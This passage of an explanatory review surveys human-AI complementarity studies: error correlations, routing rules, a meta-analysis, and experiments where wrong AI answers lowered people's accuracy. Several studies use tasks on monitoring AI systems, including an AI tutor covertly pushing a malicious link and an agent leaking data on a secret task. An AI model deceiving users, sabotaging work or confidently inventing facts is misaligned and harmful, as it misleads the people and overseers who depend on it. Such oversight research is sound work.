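Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how closely people's and machines' judgements were related. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and boat, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 pictures and gave a probability for every category. The people did not see the networks' answers. The researchers used some of the pictures to fit a statistical model of how the two sets of judgements related to each other and to the correct categories, then used the model to combine the judgements on the rest.

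In the model, each judge has a hidden score for every category. The scores include random noise, but the right category scores higher on average. The noise in two judges' scores can be correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Some pictures were easy for all six people who saw them, but at least four of the five networks got them wrong. For other pictures, the reverse was true.

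The effect of overlap follows from their formula. Let a_H and a_M measure how far the right category stands out from the noise for the person and the machine, and let ρ be the correlation. For the pair, the corresponding measure r is:

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

If a_H and a_M are both 2, a person and a machine with a correlation of 0.4 reach an r of 2.39, while two people with a correlation of 0.7 reach only 2.17. A machine can therefore be a better partner than a second person even if it is somewhat worse on its own. With these correlations, the second person becomes the better choice only when a_M falls below about 79% of a_H.

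Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a pair made up of one person and one machine beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is a different test from beating the better of the two individuals. They found complementarity only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. A large enough gap in accuracy would rule it out even if their errors were completely unrelated.

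Beating the better individual is easier in their model. The formula can be rearranged as:

r² = a_H² + (a_M − ρ a_H)² / (1 − ρ²)

The added term is a square, so it can't be negative, and the same holds with the person and the machine swapped. A combination that uses the right correlation and accuracies is therefore never worse than the person or the machine alone. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because the statistical model has the information about joint behaviour that their theorem leaves out and that the doctor with her half-page summary lacks.

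Confidence ratings improved accuracy once the model had learned how confidence related to accuracy. On the least distorted pictures, mixed pairs were 93.3% accurate when the model used both sets of confidence ratings and corrected for each judge's typical mistakes, and 89.5% accurate when it did none of this. On the most distorted pictures, accuracy was 74.8% with these additions and 63.6% without them. The machines' probabilities helped more than the people's ratings, probably in part because they covered all 16 categories.

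The correlation of 0.4 comes from noisy photographs and networks that are now old. A language model that has learned from doctors' writing may share more of their errors. The people in this experiment also judged independently, whereas a doctor who reads the AI summary before trying to remember the visit may adopt its mistakes. Their errors would then overlap more, and comparing her memory with the summary would reveal fewer of them.

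### A score that comes too late

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is still useful as evidence, despite the objections that it is known only after the fact and ignores what it takes to achieve the gain. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Here the process is the whole procedure by which a person consults an AI and reaches a decision. If that procedure has often beaten both the person and the AI working alone, a patient has some reason to accept its next result, even though nobody can yet check whether it is correct.

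Further information can outweigh the evidence. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. No pair can beat an AI that makes no errors, but a person who always followed such an AI would be perfectly reliable. And a pair may achieve complementarity overall while doing worse for some group of patients, as in the severity example. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want other evidence too, such as tests under real conditions, staff training and monitoring for errors.

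They deal with cost by subtracting it from the gain:

net gain = Δ − λc

Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better judge, c is the time or other resources that working together takes, and λ is the smallest reduction in error an institution would accept per unit of c. Suppose a pair cuts the error rate by 2 percentage points and needs three extra minutes per patient. If the hospital requires at least half a point per minute, the net gain is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points. If the pair needs five extra minutes, the net gain is −0.5 points, and the hospital would do better to use the time elsewhere. The choice of λ is a judgement about priorities, so Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to state it and justify it.

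They imagine a forensic laboratory where an examiner compares voices in recordings with the help of software. She and the software nearly always agree, and further checks would improve accuracy only slightly while delaying court cases. The laboratory can reasonably skip those checks and still be reliable, because it uses the software only on the kinds of recordings for which the software has been validated, and colleagues review the results.

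The reply works only if the next case resembles those in the record. A hospital might find that for a year its doctors do better with AI summaries than either does alone, and then replace the model that writes the summaries. The new model may make fewer errors but share more of them with the doctors, or make errors where the doctors have learned not to look. Ferrario and colleagues accept that such updates weaken the evidence, and recommend that institutions record the updates and test the doctors and AI together again.

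## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Four of the seven clinical studies did not find complementarity, and a much larger collection of experiments tended to show the same result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two working together. Their search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, and the participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online.

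On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A doctor who got 70 questions right alone, and 76 with the help of an AI that got 80 right alone, would have been typical.

### Averaging 370 comparisons

Some experiments scored accuracy, others the size of errors or the quality of a piece of work. To average them, Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

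g = c × (M_pair − M_baseline) / s

M_pair and M_baseline are the two average scores, s is the standard deviation of participants' scores, and c is a correction for small samples (about 0.98 with 40 participants).

On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (average g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (average g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Because g measures differences in standard deviations, it can't be read as a number of extra correct answers. If participants' accuracy in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these values would put the pair 2.3 points below the better party and 6.4 points above people alone. With a standard deviation of 5 points, both differences would be half as large.

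The 0.64 is probably somewhat too high. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which is what would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The −0.23 showed no such pattern, and Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a preference for publishing successes would have raised it. It may be slightly too low, though, because they compared the pair with whichever scored higher, people or AI. When the two are close, luck helps decide which scores higher, so that score tends to overstate performance a little, which makes the pair look worse.

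The average also covers very different results. Almost 98% of the variation between comparisons was more than sampling error could explain. Two features of the experiments accounted for some of it:

| Comparisons | Pair against the better party (g) |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 |
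| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and choice tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the choice tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job before the person picked an answer. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, too few to show whether doing so is better.

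The difference between −0.54 and +0.46 is much larger. One experiment in the collection shows this contrast within a single design. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people with the AI reached 69%, still below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI reached 90%.

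Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be right, but part of the difference would arise anyway, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who ignores the AI completely does as well as the better of the two when she is the better one, but worse when the AI is. To match a stronger AI, she would have to copy every answer.

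Two popular remedies made no significant difference on average: showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, and showing them its confidence.

The collection ends about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of the experiments could have used language models like those of 2026. It also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, since there would be nothing to compare the pair with. Researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble those people give to AI at work.

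### A newer model and harder questions

Xu and colleagues, whose study of GPT-5-mini's confidence ratings was mentioned earlier, tested whether a more recent model would change the result. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some were about graduate-level science, some required facts that take several web searches to find, and some were about a detail in a long story. Others involved judging whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a conversation was suspicious.

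The researchers recruited 420 people with fact-checking experience and used their majority answer to each question. GPT-5-mini got 98% of one set of 300 questions right, so they left that set out of the comparison. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune several routing rules based on confidence, and tested the rules on the other 952.

People were right on 49.9% of these questions, GPT-5-mini on 68.9% and the best routing rule on 69.3%. The rule's gain over the model is about four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the result shows no clear gain.

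One reason is that there was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a rule that always picked a correct answer when there was one would have reached about 78% accuracy. The other reason is that the rules couldn't identify those questions and sent 93% to 99% of all questions to the model. On the suspicious conversations, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

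The people in this study could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Some of their errors may therefore have come from an AI, which would have increased the overlap with GPT-5-mini's errors.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people directly. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from the questions that the model had answered correctly:

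| GPT-5-mini's own answer | Questions | People alone | People shown two AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The first gain is 17.4 points. The second is 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The first row had fewer questions, but they accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement.

This happened because people accepted suggestions at fairly similar rates whether or not the model was right. They adopted one of its suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In the cases where it was wrong, its second suggestion was sometimes correct, but people who took a suggestion were right 22% of the time, compared with 29% for people who rejected both. From reading the individual questions, Xu and colleagues concluded that suggestions helped most when they made checking quick, for example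 by directing someone to one passage in a long story. When checking was tedious, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut.

Only right answers in the second row can carry the pair past the AI.

A second kind of help was meant to protect people's independence. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was sure of and left the others to a person. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on 20 questions about chains of facts, but the method failed on all 17 of the suspicious conversations. In one, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

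### Four outcomes and an ideal chooser

Complementarity had been hard to find partly because GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in which people and AI were almost equally accurate. Most of its 3,957 questions resemble the work of checking on AI systems, such as judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. The study had 416 participants. Three of them answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

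People were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Together with the published share of questions on which only one of them was right, this gives four outcomes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

An ideal chooser, who picks a correct answer whenever either party has one, would be right on 78.0% of the questions. Its gain over each party follows by subtraction:

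Gain over Sonnet = (49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5) − (49.8 + 15.5) = 12.7

Gain over people = (49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5) − (49.8 + 12.7) = 15.5

In each line, everything cancels except the share of questions that only the other party got right. Since the 49.8% is common to both, the better party must be the one with the larger share to itself. So the gain over the better party is always the smaller of the two one-sided shares:

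Gain over the better party = min(only people right, only AI right)

Here the ideal gain is 12.7 points. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only the people were right in 8.9% of cases and only GPT-5-mini was right in about 28%, so the ideal gain over the model alone was 8.9 points. The 28% made the model more accurate than the people but did not add to that gain.

If people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, or 21.7% of all questions. The actual figure was 12.7% of all questions. The overlap in errors therefore reduced the share of questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet by nine percentage points.

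Pairing Sonnet with another model would have helped less than pairing it with people. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means both parties are wrong on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the test questions, an ideal chooser between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1%, and one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini 74.9%, even though people and Gemini were about equally accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found the same ordering of correlations with distorted photographs, but they correlated hidden scores, so the numbers aren't comparable.

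However, the choice of tasks is a good reason not to treat 78.0% as a target. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with room for improvement, so they looked for ones on which a trial model scored below 70%, and they dropped several candidates because models already scored around 95%. The 12.7% is therefore an estimate for tasks that are hard for models.

Some of the opportunity also comes from lucky guesses, and no rule can learn when to trust those. In one set of questions, people and Sonnet saw two chatbot replies and judged which one a user had preferred. On the test portion, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, while random guessing would average 50%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 17.0% of these questions, an apparently large opportunity, but random guessing would have been right on half of Sonnet's errors, or 23.3% of the questions.

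The answer key is sometimes wrong. In one transcript, the label implied that an AI agent's behaviour was not suspicious, so people who agreed with the model that it was suspicious were marked wrong. Shi and colleagues reread the transcript and found that the agent had leaked data, as the model said. The label seems to have recorded only whether the agent's secret task had succeeded. Faulty labels like this can lead a study to count a correct AI answer as an error and to credit people who wrongly reject it with correcting the AI.

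### More help, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues tested revised versions of the two kinds of help. In one version, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with reasons. The researchers showed the answers in random order, without the model's confidence, to discourage people from just taking the first. In the other version, Gemini split the question into parts.

Overall accuracy changed little. People were right on 62.5% of the questions without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's parts. The small drop with Sonnet hides two larger changes. People's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet answered correctly alone, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong.

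Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions. With its help, people answered 20.6% of those correctly, which is about 7.1% of all questions. That share had been 12.7% without help, so the help removed more than two fifths of the ideal chooser's opportunity to improve on Sonnet. An ideal chooser would now reach only about 72.4% accuracy, although people were almost as accurate overall as before. The pattern was similar with Gemini's help, where people's accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

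The list of alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was correct, people who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages and 16% of the time on the preferred replies. With the parts, Gemini usually left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the answers itself.

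Suggestions slightly raised people's accuracy on the model's errors in the study by Xu and colleagues, but lowered it a good deal here. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues offered suggestions only on questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure. People working alone answered just 19.3% of the model's errors on those questions correctly, so they had fewer correct answers to give up.

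These results don't prove that the help caused the fall. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned to them. They describe the comparison as observational. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people supplied all the unassisted answers to the 640 robot questions, so one unusually careful or careless participant could have noticeably changed the result. The advice was also worse than it might have been, because for certain factual questions the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. On one set of these questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without help.

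Such comparisons can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the data, one set of questions had about seven answers per question in the unassisted condition and about three in the assisted conditions. A vote among seven people is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so the extra answers made the unassisted condition look better than it was. Shi and colleagues noticed this and discarded them.

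### Choosing between answers already given

Even with unassisted human answers, a good routing rule could have gained 12.7 points. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, adjustment and type of human answer. For each combination, they reported the best rule, which they chose using the test results. This makes the rules look better than they are, yet the average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone.

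The results look a little better when pooled over all the test questions. The best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The average of −0.3 is lower mainly because it compares each rule with either people or the model, whichever did better on each task. This is a harder standard than beating Sonnet overall, because people do better on some tasks and the model on others. By either measure, the rules gained at most about one of the 12 available points.

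The problem was again discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time. For people, the figure was 64%, based on agreement among the three participants. Chance would give 50%. These signals are useful, but a routing rule has to compare two of them and find the minority of cases in which the less accurate party is right. One rule, fitted to Gemini's results, always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 test questions that only people had answered correctly.

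Asking the model repeatedly didn't solve this. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. A rule that treated this agreement as confidence kept Sonnet's answers and discarded 39 correct human ones.

Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by subject. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people tended to be right on simple factual searches and on conversations involving social manipulation, while GPT-5-mini did better with long chains of facts and technical threats. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each new question and sent it to people or to the AI. Averaged over the eight tasks, this method scored about a point below AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It beat the AI at detecting deceptive messages but did clearly worse on cultural knowledge. People's strengths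 seem to depend a good deal on the particular set of questions.

### Two studies in which the combination won

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking. AI alone was 87.7% accurate, people alone were 80.6% accurate, and a hybrid of the two was 89.3% accurate. The hybrid's 1.6-point gain over the AI is equivalent to removing about one in eight of the AI's errors. Xu and colleagues used these results to plan their own experiment. Rishub Jain also led the two larger projects that followed, so rival teams' differing outlooks don't explain why those projects found so little improvement.

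The form of help may partly explain this. Just showing people the AI's output often didn't work in the fact-checking study either. According to Shi and colleagues, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had found without its verdict. This let them check the evidence without having an answer to copy. The approach suits fact-checking because a good source can settle the question. It is less clear what evidence would show which of two replies somebody preferred.

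The other success comes from a business game. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom experiment manage the stock of a product over many periods. In each period, a player orders some quantity, sells what customers want if it is in stock, and pays to store the rest. Deliveries take time, and some orders get lost. Every participant played three games, each with a different division of labour, and the researchers randomised which game went with which. The scores are profits, adjusted so that games can be compared:

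| Who decided | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A person advised by the language model and formula | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the language model's advice scored 0.052 higher than the model alone, or about 11%. Every player had some form of advice, so the experiment didn't strictly test people alone. Still, unaided players would have had to do far better than players with the formula to change the conclusion. Having people in charge also mattered, since the score was no higher than the model's own when they only gave occasional guidance.

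An average gain could arise without any individual doing better with the AI than both would have done alone, if weak players copied the AI and strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how many individuals did better than both. No one played the same game with and without the AI's advice, but comparing groups can give a minimum. Suppose the AI alone earns 100, and 70% of players earn more than 110 with its advice, but only 30% do without it (invented numbers). If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 40% of people must be able to earn more than 110 with the advice but not without it. With the advice, those people do better than either they or the AI would alone. From the actual results, Baek and colleagues put the minimum at 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game.

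Combining the two probably worked here partly because players could see when the model had misjudged something. Baek and colleagues found that people stepped in when the model failed to recognise, for example, that an order had been lost, which is much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Players also saw results after every period and could adjust, whereas participants in the two question-answering studies answered each question once and moved on. And because an order is a quantity, a player who disagreed with the AI could choose a number between the AI's and their own.

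These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to test each one separately. The successful fact-checking study involved neither quantities nor repeated feedback. Similar accuracy isn't enough either, since people and AI were about equally accurate in Shi and colleagues' study, and combining them brought almost no gain.

### Less room as models improve

People can improve on an AI's answers only where it is wrong, so they can't raise accuracy by more than its error rate. GPT-5-mini was 98.3% accurate on the 300 questions that Xu and colleagues set aside, so perfect human partners could have added only 1.7 percentage points.

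Below that limit, how much people can add to a better model depends on which questions it has improved on. The opportunity in the table is the ideal chooser's accuracy minus the model's. It stays the same if the model learns to answer questions that nobody could answer before, but shrinks if the model learns to answer ones that people already could. Shi and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on almost the same questions, which allows a rough comparison with Sonnet.

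| Task | Qwen correct | Opportunity with Qwen | Sonnet correct | Opportunity with Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5% | 19.9 | 72.8% | 10.9 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40.3% | 16.4 | 49.2% | 11.3 |
| Safe and unsafe robot tasks | 76.9% | 13.9 | 78.3% | 10.0 |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 63.8% | 20.0 | 68.9% | 16.0 |

On cultural knowledge, Sonnet was 11.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the ideal chooser's accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, from 81.4% to 83.7%. Most of Sonnet's advantage was on questions that people could have answered. The opportunity was also larger with Qwen than with Sonnet on the other four tasks.

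This isn't a strict rule, because on the reasoning puzzles Gemini was slightly less accurate than Sonnet yet left people less to correct. The models also come from different developers, so the table compares a weak model with a stronger one rather than tracking one model as it improves.

The meta-analysis suggests the same. Human-AI pairs usually gained on tasks where people were better than the AI, and usually lost where the AI was better. As AI systems improve, more tasks will move into the second group. People will have fewer AI errors to correct, which will make those errors harder to find.

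Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who makes a system slightly less accurate overall may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. Some of the corrections that Shi and colleagues counted were of this kind. On the more clearly specified robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet rightly accepted. A count of correct answers treats refusing a safe instruction and carrying out an unsafe one as equally bad.

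## How wrong AI answers change people's judgement and memory

People can correct an AI's errors only if they don't make the same errors themselves. Shi and colleagues found signs that people can pick up a model's errors from its suggestions, but could not prove it. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without an AI, and found that its wrong answers cause errors that people would otherwise have avoided. Most of these experiments record people's answers and their confidence in them. One tests memory by having an AI question people about something they saw, then asking them what they saw.

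### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films. People could always leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and the researchers counted both as declining to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would be likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. For example, Asenath has a pet cat in the cartoon *Joseph: King of Dreams*, but the model answered a monkey, a falcon and a dove on different occasions.

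In the first experiment, people who could send the questions to the model declined to answer 6% of them, compared with 36% for people who couldn't. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three stored answers for each question. This time people declined to answer 3% of the questions with the AI and 44% without it.

The three later experiments also measured accuracy. When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one of these experiments, people also rated their confidence in each answer, and the average rating rose from 30 out of 100 without the AI to 76 with it.

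The table shows the results of another of these studies, with 843 participants. Half of them earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. A reminder of this rule appeared with every question. The figures for wrong answers are what remains after subtracting right answers and declined questions from the total.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
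| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, no payment | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, payment | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

When people weren't paid, the AI added about 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. About 30 of these replaced an "I don't know" and the other 17 replaced right answers, so some people must have given up a right answer they knew, or could have guessed, for the AI's.

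Payment helped people with the AI a little. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often, and got 16% right instead of 10.5%. Without the AI, payment made people decline more often but didn't help them get more answers right, so the gain with the AI probably came from people rejecting its advice.

They still answered far too often. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure of being right. At the rates in the table, people would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it, whereas declining all six would cost them nothing.

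Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline questions more often, but that the AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments with payment clearly showed that it did. In the experiment in the table, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the AI and by 6 with it. In the experiment that asked about confidence, where people read the payment rule only once, payment had no clear effect on declining, with or without the AI.

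In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether people wanted it or not. Without payment, people got 7% of the questions right. Copying every AI answer would have produced about the same result, 6% to 11% on average, because one of the 18 stored answers correctly described a cartoon turtle as green and another described a football team's shirts as white, which the answer key would also have accepted.

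The participants had no way of knowing that the AI was nearly always wrong, so they may have been relying on it sensibly when they said "I don't know" less often. Marcoccia and colleagues reject that explanation because the AI was so unreliable, but anyone whose experience with chatbots had been good had some reason to expect a right answer. When the researchers put the same six questions to three newer models in July 2026, the models often got five right. The experiments show how much harm a wrong answer does to people who trust it, but not that trusting the AI was foolish. They also didn't test an AI that is usually right, with which fewer people saying "I don't know" might be an improvement.

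### Right and wrong advice in one experiment

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI's advice was right. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

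Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o next to each question. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the AI and 238 had access to it.

People without the AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Average confidence was 77% for people with access and 65% for people without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

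Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum, but still directs the reasoning.

The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because the AI's wrong answers were ones that already tempt people, and people without the AI got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 points, is a better measure of the harm. If the AI affected accuracy only when people opened the chat, which they did on 53% of these questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points in those cases. So most of the people who gave the AI's wrong answer would probably have got the question wrong without it.

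The same figures give a rough idea of what would happen with a better or worse AI. If q is the share of questions that the AI answers correctly, people's accuracy with access to it is:

accuracy = 71.0% × q + 31.5% × (1 − q)

In the experiment the AI's accuracy, q, was about one half, which gives an accuracy of 51% for people using the AI. This is better than people did alone. People would do worse with the AI than without it only if q fell below about 36%, and they would do worse than the AI itself if q rose above about 52%. Complementarity, where people and the AI together do better than either alone, is possible only between those two values.

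The calculation assumes that people would use a better AI only as often as they used this one, which is unlikely over a long period. It also assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to people's, which was true here because the questions the AI got wrong were chosen at random. Real models tend to fail on questions that people also find hard, so people could correct fewer of the AI's errors.

### When people use good advice too little

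If GPT-4o had been right on 90% of the questions and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 67%, 23 points below the AI. Most of the difference would come from questions where they never opened the chat. So people in the experiment that gave cognitive surrender its name also often relied on the AI too little.

Under-reliance was also the main problem in the four clinical studies where Campagner and colleagues found no complementarity, including the one with radiologists reading knee scans. People under-rely on human advice too. According to a 2006 review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. A doctor who guesses that a patient weighs 60 kg and hears a colleague guess 75 kg would typically settle on about 65 kg.

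People in the film quiz probably copied almost everything partly because they could read the AI's answer before they had thought of their own. The radiologists had given their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so they had an answer to compare it with and perhaps to defend. They had also trained for years to read that kind of image, whereas many people in the quiz had probably never seen some of the films.

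These experiments didn't directly test either explanation, and they differ in many other ways. But the contrast is a good reason not to give everyone the same warning about AI. Telling people to trust it less would have helped those in the film quiz and hurt the radiologists.

### Doubting, checking and acting

Catching a wrong answer usually takes several steps. Suppose an AI summary wrongly gives the doctor's patient no allergies. She has to doubt the summary, check it against the file, and then act on what she finds. The chance that she catches the error is:

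P(caught) = P(doubts) × P(checks, if she doubts) × P(acts correctly, if she checks)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 60% and 70% (invented numbers), she catches 21% of such errors. Training that made her doubt every summary would raise this only to 42%, because she would still skip some checks and misread some files. The formula leaves out people who reject a wrong answer without checking because they already know the right one.

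Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments to see what people did after opening the AI chat and getting a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and got the question right 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7% of the time.

A time limit made people more likely to reject a wrong AI answer but still get the question wrong. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question. They rejected 20% of the wrong answers they saw, only slightly less than participants without a limit. This 20% consisted of 6% where they then gave the right answer and 14% where they still got the question wrong. Running out of time counted as a mistake, which may explain some of this.

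In the third experiment, 450 people worked either under ordinary conditions or with both payment and feedback. Those with payment and feedback earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This helped them tell right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% under ordinary conditions, and followed right advice slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right advice too.

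Payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from a wrong answer compared with having no AI, though:

| | Ordinary conditions | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI gives a right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI gives a wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

A wrong AI answer lowered people's scores by about 12 points under ordinary conditions and by 19 with payment and feedback. People who try harder have more right answers to abandon when the AI is wrong. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, because people got either both or neither. Feedback may be hard to reproduce at work. For example, a doctor who avoids penicillin because an AI summary lists an allergy may never find out whether the summary was right.

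These studies do not show how carefully people thought before they followed the AI. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that people followed as surrender, whether they had worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing or had not read it at all. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere. A final answer can show that a person accepted an error, but not whether they failed to doubt it, failed to check it or checked it badly.

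In the pooled results, the AI's errors affected people more if they trusted AI more, and less if they enjoyed demanding thinking or did better on a short intelligence test. Since nobody assigned people to these groups, the differences don't show that lowering someone's trust would make them better at spotting errors.

### Judging how much an AI knows

Whether someone doubts an answer depends partly on how reliable they think the AI is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence. When people read the models' usual explanations, their confidence was less well calibrated than the models' and separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

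Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence. People's calibration usually remained worse than the models', but their confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely. A model's probabilities can therefore indicate that an answer may be wrong even when its usual explanation does not.

One answer in the film quiz described Monica, the heroine of the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, as driving a 2007 Fiat 500, and connected the car with her "practical and resourceful nature". She actually drives a Toyota. Details like these make an answer sound as though it came from someone who had seen the film, and nothing in the wording suggests a guess.

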